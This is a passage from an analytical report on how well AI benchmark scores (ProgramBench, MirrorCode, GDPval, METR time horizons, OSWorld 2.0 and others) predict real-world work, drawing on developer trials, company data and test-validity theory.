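Program size doesn't explain the disagreement, although large programs are harder on both benchmarks. ProgramBench includes very large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which makes them smaller than gotree, and Opus 4.7 solved none of those either. Lines of code are a crude measure, though. MirrorCode's qsv_select, which only selects and reorders the columns of a table, is listed at 87,000 lines.

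The choice of programs can also change the score within one benchmark. The MirrorCode study used all 25 programs, while the current leaderboard drops the ten small ones and raises the budget to 10 billion tokens. A model that solved all ten small programs and four of the other fifteen would score 56% on the full set but 27% on the leaderboard's selection. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but a reader who sees only the name "MirrorCode" could easily miss this.

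Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. MirrorCode's developers screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

Yang and colleagues instead made agents write in a different language from the original, which makes it harder to copy from memory. Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by about 4 points, and the others hardly changed. The Opus models may have been relying on memory, or the new language may just have suited the job less well. Either way, memory would help on both benchmarks, so it is unlikely to explain a score of 56% on one and zero on the other.

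Neither benchmark shows how well people would do on its tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimates that gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Yang and colleagues did no formal study with people, but guess that an average program would take them days, weeks or months. A zero on ProgramBench therefore doesn't show that the models are worse than human engineers, who might not pass every hidden test either.

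#### Which differences matter

Luck, the choice of models and the time limit cannot explain Opus 4.7's results, and the pass mark explains very little. Test quality has a large measured effect, but only within ProgramBench. The most likely causes of the gap are the visible tests and the selection of feasible programs, though the evidence for both is indirect. Running ProgramBench's smaller programs with two thirds of the tests visible would be a fairly easy way to check.

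The two benchmarks may also differ in what they measure. In the interview with Snorkel AI, Yang says that ProgramBench tests curiosity as well as programming, because even an excellent engineer will fail without probing the original program enough. MirrorCode gives the agent visible tests that replace part of that probing, so its results are more relevant to projects that come with good tests, such as moving working software to a new language. ProgramBench is closer to a job in which the agent has to discover what the software should do.

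### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Results differ even more between two tests of paid work, OpenAI's GDPval (2025) and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 finished freelance projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
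|---|---|---|
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical deliverables | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, games, architectural designs |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which version is the AI's | Human evaluators, who ask whether a client would accept the work |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's version | At least as good as the professional's version |
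| GPT-5 (2025) | About 40% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | About 85% | 6.25% |

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, matching or beating the professional on just under half of the tasks. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, scored 2.5%. Fable 5 later raised that record to 15.8%, still far below the scores on GDPval.

Task length is a more promising explanation for the gap than noise, which is clearly not the cause, or the stated pass marks, which are nearly the same. Under Ord's half-life account, a model's success rate on a 29-hour task is its success rate on a 7-hour task raised to the power 29/7. Given GPT-5's 40% on the shorter tasks, this predicts about 2% on the longer ones, close to its actual 1.7%. But given GPT-5.5's 85%, it predicts 51%, about eight times the actual score, and Ord's later, more gradual curve would predict an even higher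 figure. Length may explain some of the gap, but something else must account for most of it for the newer model.

The most obvious possible explanation is that the evaluations test different kinds of work. Language models can produce text and tables directly, but to make a 3D model or an animation they have to operate other software and judge the result by eye. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the few projects that agents completed well were mostly in areas such as audio, images, writing and data visualisation. That pattern fits the explanation, but there were too few successes to prove it.

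The judges' tasks may also differ more than the pass marks suggest. A professional comparing two reports can prefer the AI's version for its clear layout even if it contains a mistake. In the first GDPval results, OpenAI noted that Opus 4.1 was particularly strong on formatting and layout. An evaluator deciding whether a client would accept a building design is more likely to reject it over a single missing room. To measure this effect, the same judges would have to judge the same deliverables both ways.

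The percentages also give a misleading impression of progress. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the score rose by 45 points on GDPval but by less than 5 on the Remote Labor Index, which looks like near stagnation. In log-odds, the gains were about 2.1 and 1.35. The difference between those gains is well within the margin of error, because GPT-5 succeeded on only 4 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 freelance projects and GPT-5.5 on 15. The two tests give different estimates of how much paid work these models can do, but their results are compatible with similar rates of improvement.

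### A steady line and an exponential curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It relies on the same idea as item response theory. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$, multiplied by a slope $a$ for that benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

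Because some of the same models were tested on different benchmarks, the fit can place an easy test from 2023 and a hard one from 2026 on the same scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by arbitrarily setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and 13 and 15 would have worked equally well.

The best models' scores on this index have risen by a roughly steady number of points a year since 2024, while the time horizon on METR's chart has multiplied by a roughly steady factor. A reader could take the first trend as evidence of ordinary progress and the second as evidence of explosive growth.

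The two patterns are the same pattern in different units. METR's equation gives each model an ability $\alpha$, in log-odds, and converts it into minutes with $T_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If the slope $\beta$ stays the same, the horizon doubles every time $\alpha$ rises by $\beta$, so steady growth in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon. In the invented figures below, the index rises by 15 points a year and the horizon doubles with every 5 points.

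| Year | Capability index | 50% time horizon | Increase in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 15 minutes | |
| 1 | 150 | 2 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 2 | 165 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 180 | 128 hours | 112 hours |

Nguyen and Fithian's comparison supports this reading because METR's published horizons matched their unconverted ability estimates almost perfectly. The third column would also be a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

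Each 15-point step is equal on the index, while on the horizon scale the last step is 64 times as large as the first. Neither scale is more correct, but they suit different purposes. Hours are more useful for judging which projects an AI could take on. Points or the logarithm of the horizon are better for detecting a change in the rate of progress, because an exponential curve looks steeper every year even when its growth rate is constant.

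The two measures would truly disagree if only one of their trends changed pace, for example if the horizon began to double twice as fast while the index kept rising by 15 points a year. This might happen if models reached a range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises with the time humans need, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. It could also happen if models improved faster at software than at other subjects, since METR's suite is mostly software tasks and the index covers a much wider range.

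### Why correlated tests can rank models differently

Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, but much of that correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. It is therefore weaker evidence than people sometimes assume that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged four to twelve, but not among children who are all eight.

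Suppose that two tests both measure a model's general ability, and that each score also depends on something specific to that test, such as skill with spreadsheets or a well-suited harness. If general ability varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific part with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between the tests is

$$r = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.92$$

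If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.92, the tests agree on about 87% of pairs. Among only the leading models of a single season, general ability varies by just 2 points, while the specific part still varies by 3. The correlation therefore falls to 0.31, and the tests agree on only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

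For anyone choosing between the latest models, tests can be nearly useless for predicting each other's winner, even when they agree almost perfectly that this year's models are better than last year's. A specific strength can affect one test's results more than another's. For example, Opus 4.6's long horizon depended heavily on a few tasks that reward optimising a program's performance. The capabilities index would give this strength much less weight because it averages over many other kinds of task.

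## Whether benchmark scores predict results in real work

A workplace differs from a benchmark more than most benchmarks differ from each other, so results at work should be harder to predict than results on another benchmark. To test a prediction, researchers need a score from before the work starts, a measured outcome of the work, and usually a comparison suited to what they want to predict.

| Prediction | Outcome to measure | Comparison |
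|---|---|---|
| Which of two models will do better | Accepted work from each model | The same kinds of job, assigned to the two models at random |
| How often a model will succeed | The share of jobs that the customer accepts | None, if the jobs are typical of the work in question |
| How much work a model will save | All the human time spent, including instructions, checks and repairs | The same kinds of job without AI |

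A benchmark can rank models correctly without predicting how often they succeed at real work or whether they save time. Suppose two models score 95% and 90% on a benchmark but succeed on 60% and 50% of jobs in an office. The benchmark ranked them correctly but overstated their success rates by 35 and 40 percentage points. If checking each result takes longer than doing the job by hand, neither model saves any time.

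### Developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial tested how much work AI saves experienced open-source developers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded how long they took. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in time should come from the AI rather than the choice of tasks.

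Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20% on average, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

The slowdown seems to clash with benchmark scores from the same period, but it is much less surprising given how well the developers knew their projects. Many of them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. METR had found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. By that measure, an hour's work for one of these developers is 5 to 18 hours' work for a newcomer. With the slope used earlier to explain METR's equation, the model would complete only 5–16% of such tasks alone. This isn't a prediction of the slowdown, because the developers worked alongside the AI instead of leaving it to finish.

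The tools in that trial are now far out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

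Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers both unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Withholding the tasks where AI helps most can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

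The second problem was that developers increasingly ran several agents at once. Someone who starts an agent on one task and spends the next two hours on another may not know how much time to record for the first. A trial that times one task at a time also misses much of the benefit of working this way.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from newer models as material. The selection of tasks also suggests that the true speed-up was larger, but the data can't show how much larger. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made them less willing to do tedious work by hand.

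*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. The developers' expectations therefore seem to have some predictive value. This also supports METR's worry about missing tasks, since developers were most likely to withhold the ones where they expected the largest savings.

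Every alternative design has a drawback. METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer developers might join, and the comparison would be less precise. METR could also give every developer the same tasks. But the original trial differed from a benchmark because developers did their own work on code they knew, and assigned tasks would remove that difference.

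Surveys avoid these difficulties, but the 2025 trial is a strong reason to distrust them. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value if people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

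Looking back to March 2025, the respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But the developers in the trial underestimated how long their work took with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the respondents made an error of the same size, a reported threefold speed-up would actually be twofold.

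### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish real tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. The estimates depend on how long the task would take a person.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. So, if the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task they could complete at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Benchmarks correctly predicted the direction of this change.

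Benchmark scores predicted the agents' success rates less well. METR's time horizon for the best recent models is reportedly about a working week. With a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as before, METR's equation predicts success on about 93% of three-hour tasks and 87% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about half the predicted rate on the shorter tasks and less than half on the longer ones. Background knowledge, scoring and the choice of tasks could each account for some of the gap.

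Background knowledge could explain the whole gap between predicted and actual success. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort describe a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. METR's equation predicts 73% to 42% success on tasks of that length, and the actual rate of 46% falls within that range. For tasks estimated at six hours, the equation predicts 57% to 27%, and the actual rate is 35%. The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the range is wide and comes from a small experiment on METR's own code.

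The scoring rule also affects OpenAI's figures, which exclude any task in which a person had to help. In the company's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If that were still true in October, the agents and researchers together would have completed over 70% of such tasks. OpenAI has since changed its method, so combining the two sets of figures may be inaccurate.

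Some outcomes are hard to classify. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success charts in September left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 45 fail and 15 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 47%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. An error of that size is too small to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

Which tasks researchers delegate could raise or lower the figures. A researcher may keep the quick, easy jobs and delegate the tedious ones, or delegate only what the agent is likely to manage. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

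Such a change could have a large effect, because success varies widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 30% to 60% of the total. The overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved.

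People also become more ambitious as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's bands control for task length, but researchers may also be delegating harder or vaguer tasks of the same length.

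OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including ones that nobody would normally delegate. It could also pay skilled outsiders to do some of the same tasks. If the outsiders took ten times as long as the researchers, background knowledge would probably explain most of the gap.

#### From success to time saved

Even an accurate success rate doesn't tell a researcher how much time an agent will save. Let $t$ be the time the researcher would need for a task, $s$ the agent's chance of success, and $c$ the time the researcher spends on instructions and checking. If the researcher notices every failure and then does the task from scratch, the expected saving is

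$$\text{time saved} = s\,t - c$$

The table applies this to a three-hour task, using OpenAI's three success rates as examples.

| Chance of success | Saving if $c$ is 15 minutes | Saving if $c$ is 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 minutes | −15 minutes |
| 46% | 68 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 79% | 127 minutes | 82 minutes |

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. Monitoring a training run may be a good example, since a person can often confirm a reported fault quickly. If checking takes an hour, the agent with a 25% success rate takes more of the researcher's time than it saves. The formula leaves out the harm from unnoticed failures and the value of failed attempts that a person can repair.

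The formula leaves out the agent's running time because the researcher can do something else in the meantime. OpenAI's researchers often do this. More than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. Both figures measure activity, so time an agent spends on the wrong problem counts as much as time spent solving the right one.

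OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they would give up to keep the agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. This suggests the agents are very useful to these researchers, but the choice was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

### The pace of research at a whole company

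Saving time on individual tasks may not speed up a research project by the same factor, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power, a decision or a good idea. One way to estimate the overall effect is to start from a measured output, such as code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried.

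In a simple version of the argument, research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code if everything else stays the same, so eight times as much code produces twice as much research. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount has only quadrupled, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

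METR later looked for the effect on Anthropic's models themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR did about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work.

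METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

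The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the internal models make it untenable to claim that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, though someone who saw only the public models could argue this. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the internal models.

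METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to use as a comparison, so it had to compare the company with its own past. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement about causes, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the measured change of pace.

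Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR relied on it for its conclusions. But METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

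The assessment provides good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, and moderate evidence that AI is the main reason. It can't show whether those scores predict performance in other work, because the outcome it measures is a set of benchmark scores. Lorica similarly notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If progress on vaguer work has sped up less, the index would not show it.

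An uncertain estimate can still be useful for safety decisions, because an assessor who waits for a precise figure could miss that a model has crossed a warning threshold. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

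The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The ratings come partly from Claude. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents completed 46% of that, agents would have done about 18% of the total.

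### Occupations and skills that benchmarks leave out

All of these field studies involve software or AI research. To apply benchmark scores to the wider economy, a forecaster also needs to know which jobs the benchmarks cover. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. They had GPT-5 match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities in each. Two people checked 90 of these matches, and agreement was about 90%.

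Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields received little attention, even those where people work mainly on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The likely reason is that benchmark developers favour fields in which they can easily write instructions and check results, as Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude. Management has plenty of tasks, but it may take a year to tell whether a hiring decision was good.

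The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks test getting information and working with computers, but few test interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 85% of the skills in the study's classification, but that figure doesn't show the imbalance because a skill counts as covered if it has just one example.

GDPval, the set of professional tasks on which recent models score highly, had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark. Its 220 public tasks covered 48% of the fields and 59% of the skills, while SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks covered 13% and 17%. A small benchmark designed around occupations can therefore represent the economy better than one ten times its size. The study found much lower coverage for the Remote Labor Index, but it used only nine of that benchmark's projects.

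Poor coverage distorts an average score if models are better at some kinds of work than others. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of computing tasks and 30% of all other tasks. On a benchmark with 70% computing tasks, it scores 65%. If the mix of tasks matched US employment, with 7.6% in computing, the same model would score 34%.

A forecaster can correct for this by reweighting the results if the benchmark has enough tasks in each field. At 0.3% of examples, legal work would account for only three tasks in a 1,000-task benchmark. A model that failed all three could still have a true success rate of 60%, so the forecaster would learn very little about legal work.

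Programming may be more relevant to other fields than its share of employment suggests, because people in many jobs could use software to do part of their work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept this but argue that general programming tests miss what is specific to each field. An agent that can write a program to compare two contracts may not know which differences would worry a lawyer.

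## How to judge whether a benchmark supports a claim about long work

Reweighting a benchmark to match the jobs people do corrects one difference between the test and the work, but many others can remain. Educational testing has a method for examining these differences in order. Exam boards have long had to justify using a few hours of questions to decide who may practise medicine or enter a university. Predicting months of AI work from timed tasks raises much the same problem.

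### From a performance to a decision

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Researchers spell out a theory of how the construct relates to other things, then check whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Samuel Messick later argued that validity also covers how people use a test and the consequences of that use.

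Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he has the tester write out each inference between the performance and the final decision, then look for evidence for and against it. Kane's original version has four inferences, which *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. The table applies them to AI benchmarks, with implication renamed "decision".

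| Inference | What supports it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the performance to the score | Audits of the scorer, people solving the tasks themselves | Wrong answer keys, exploits, a faulty harness |
| Generalisation: from the score to the wider set of such tasks | Many tasks chosen by a stated rule, repeated runs, fresh tasks | Too few tasks, tasks that the model saw in training |
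| Extrapolation: from those tasks to real work | Field trials, tasks taken from actual jobs | Important features of the work that the tasks lack |
| Decision: from real work to a choice | A comparison of the costs and benefits of each option | Costly errors that the score ignores |

Outcome validity and the effects of the harness both belong under scoring. For example, *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model's request to use a tool contains a stray comma, a strict harness counts the request as failed, while a more forgiving one repairs it and continues. The same output can therefore lead to failure in one evaluation and success in another.

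Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation* (2015) distinguishes the tasks that an exam could reasonably have included from the wider range of situations in which people need the skill. For a spreadsheet benchmark, generalisation means drawing conclusions about other spreadsheets made by the same rules, while extrapolation means drawing conclusions about an accountant closing the books at month-end, with invoices missing and colleagues slow to reply. Adding another thousand benchmark spreadsheets would strengthen only the generalisation.

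A benchmark can support a claim about how models rank even when it doesn't support a claim about how well each one performs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how researchers built a new version of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, using the original method. Models did 11–14% worse on the new photographs but stayed in the same order.

Good evidence for each inference isn't enough if the inferences don't connect. Suppose one study shows that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts well, and another shows that lawyers write good memos with a search product built on the same model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two such studies may never connect. A law firm could rely on the second study alone, so the benchmark would have added nothing to the evidence. Reynolds recommends checking whether the end of one study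 matches the start of the next in the system tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

Reynolds recounts that vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of the tools' design. A later evaluation found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

### What benchmark papers leave out

Most benchmark papers provide evidence for only part of this argument. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 leading-conference papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

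| What the paper did | Share of papers | Inference it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | Extrapolation |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% | Extrapolation |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Extrapolation |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% | Generalisation |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Extrapolation |

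Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52. A benchmark that lacks a check also isn't necessarily bad. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it covers few long agent tasks.

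Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers of benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark should measure.
2. Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should.

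They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They judge the benchmark generally valid for school maths, but want a clearer account of how it relates to logical reasoning in general. They also suggest accepting an unevaluated expression as an answer, so that an arithmetic slip doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

None of the eight recommendations is mainly about decisions, which is understandable because benchmark developers often don't know who will use their scores or for what. As a result, a benchmark could satisfy all eight and still be a poor basis for a particular decision.

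### Five questions for a scale such as human time

Benchmarks that convert success rates into an outside unit, as METR does with human time, need further checks. Nguyen and Fithian pose five questions for any such scale. The table lists each question under the inference it is most relevant to.

| Question | Inference | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the real tasks we care about? | Extrapolation | Success on unrepresentative tasks may not carry over to work |
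| Do one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well? | Generalisation | If not, a model's ability score is a poor guide to its results on other tasks in the set |
| Does the outside measure have the same clear meaning for every task, and is it accurate? | Scoring | Errors in the human times become errors in the time horizon |
| Does the measure predict which tasks AI finds hard? | Generalisation | If not, the horizon can't predict success at other task lengths |
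| Does an equal step mean an equal gain everywhere on the scale? | Decision | Someone who plans around the rate of progress needs steps that are comparable |

Some questions fit in more than one place. The third is partly about extrapolation, because it includes whether the outside measure captures the quality we care about. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answer to the first three questions is yes and investigate only the last two. So their finding that human time predicts difficulty well across most of METR's suite doesn't show whether the suite resembles real work.

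### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab, is a good test of this method because its developers took unusual care over realism. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent filing an expense claim has to read the guidelines, match receipts with bank charges, find personal details in an old report, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

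There is strong evidence that the scoring is sound. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which are checked against the final state of the computer. Programs check most of them, and an AI judge decides 11.5% of the total score. To audit the tasks, the developers had a coding agent write tests of the scorer, two people complete each task, and several frontier agents attempt it. They then looked for ways to earn credit without doing the job and for correct solutions that lost points.

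Two weaknesses remain. First, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, so small scoring errors add up. If the scorer wrongly rejected each correct checkpoint 1% of the time, independently, about 24% of perfect attempts would fail. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 serves as the AI judge and also plays the user. This might slightly favour other Claude models, though the judge's small share of the score limits the effect.

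Generalisation is less secure. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 44.3% on the public leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*. With 108 tasks, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 35% to 54%. Opus 5's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest a lot of noise:

| Effort | Tasks completed | Average share of checkpoint credit |
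|---|---|---|
| Medium | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| High | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| Extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The partial score rises steadily with effort, while the completion rate rises, falls and rises again. The developers published the tasks, the websites and the agents' runs. Other researchers can therefore repeat the study, but AI companies can also train on the material, and this contamination could become another threat to generalisation.

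Extrapolation to real work is the weakest inference. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from videos, documentation and the software itself. They based their tasks on online discussions, tutorials and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The developers also matched the tasks to occupations and their total wages. The matching shows which kinds of work the tasks resemble, but not whether an agent that completes them would do well in those jobs.

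The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 also contain little of what makes office work unpredictable. Only ten involve a situation that changes during the work, and only six test whether the agent asks the user for help. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that stay open through approvals, feedback and later events. An OSWorld 2.0 task ends with the final submission, so it can't show whether an agent would handle an objection from the finance department a week later.

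Human completion time is also a doubtful measure of how hard OSWorld 2.0 tasks are for agents. Of the tasks that people should finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. One reason is that a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, while an agent working from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The percentages are rough because few tasks are that short, but they are still a good reason not to convert an OSWorld 2.0 score into a time horizon.

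### The same scores for three decisions

#### Choosing a model for office work

A buyer can use OSWorld 2.0 to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between the leaders. On the August leaderboard, Opus 5 led Muse Spark 1.3 by about five tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The model with the highest completion rate may not be the best value. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the average cost per completed task. In the original study, this was about $350 for Opus 4.8, $195 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for about $80. Prices have changed, but the calculation shows how an accurate score could still lead a buyer to the wrong choice.

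The buyer also needs to know whether an agent causes damage outside the task. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. The harness, meaning the software that runs the model, matters too. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The gap is only eight tasks out of 101, so some of it may be luck, but it is large enough that a buyer should test the product the staff will use.

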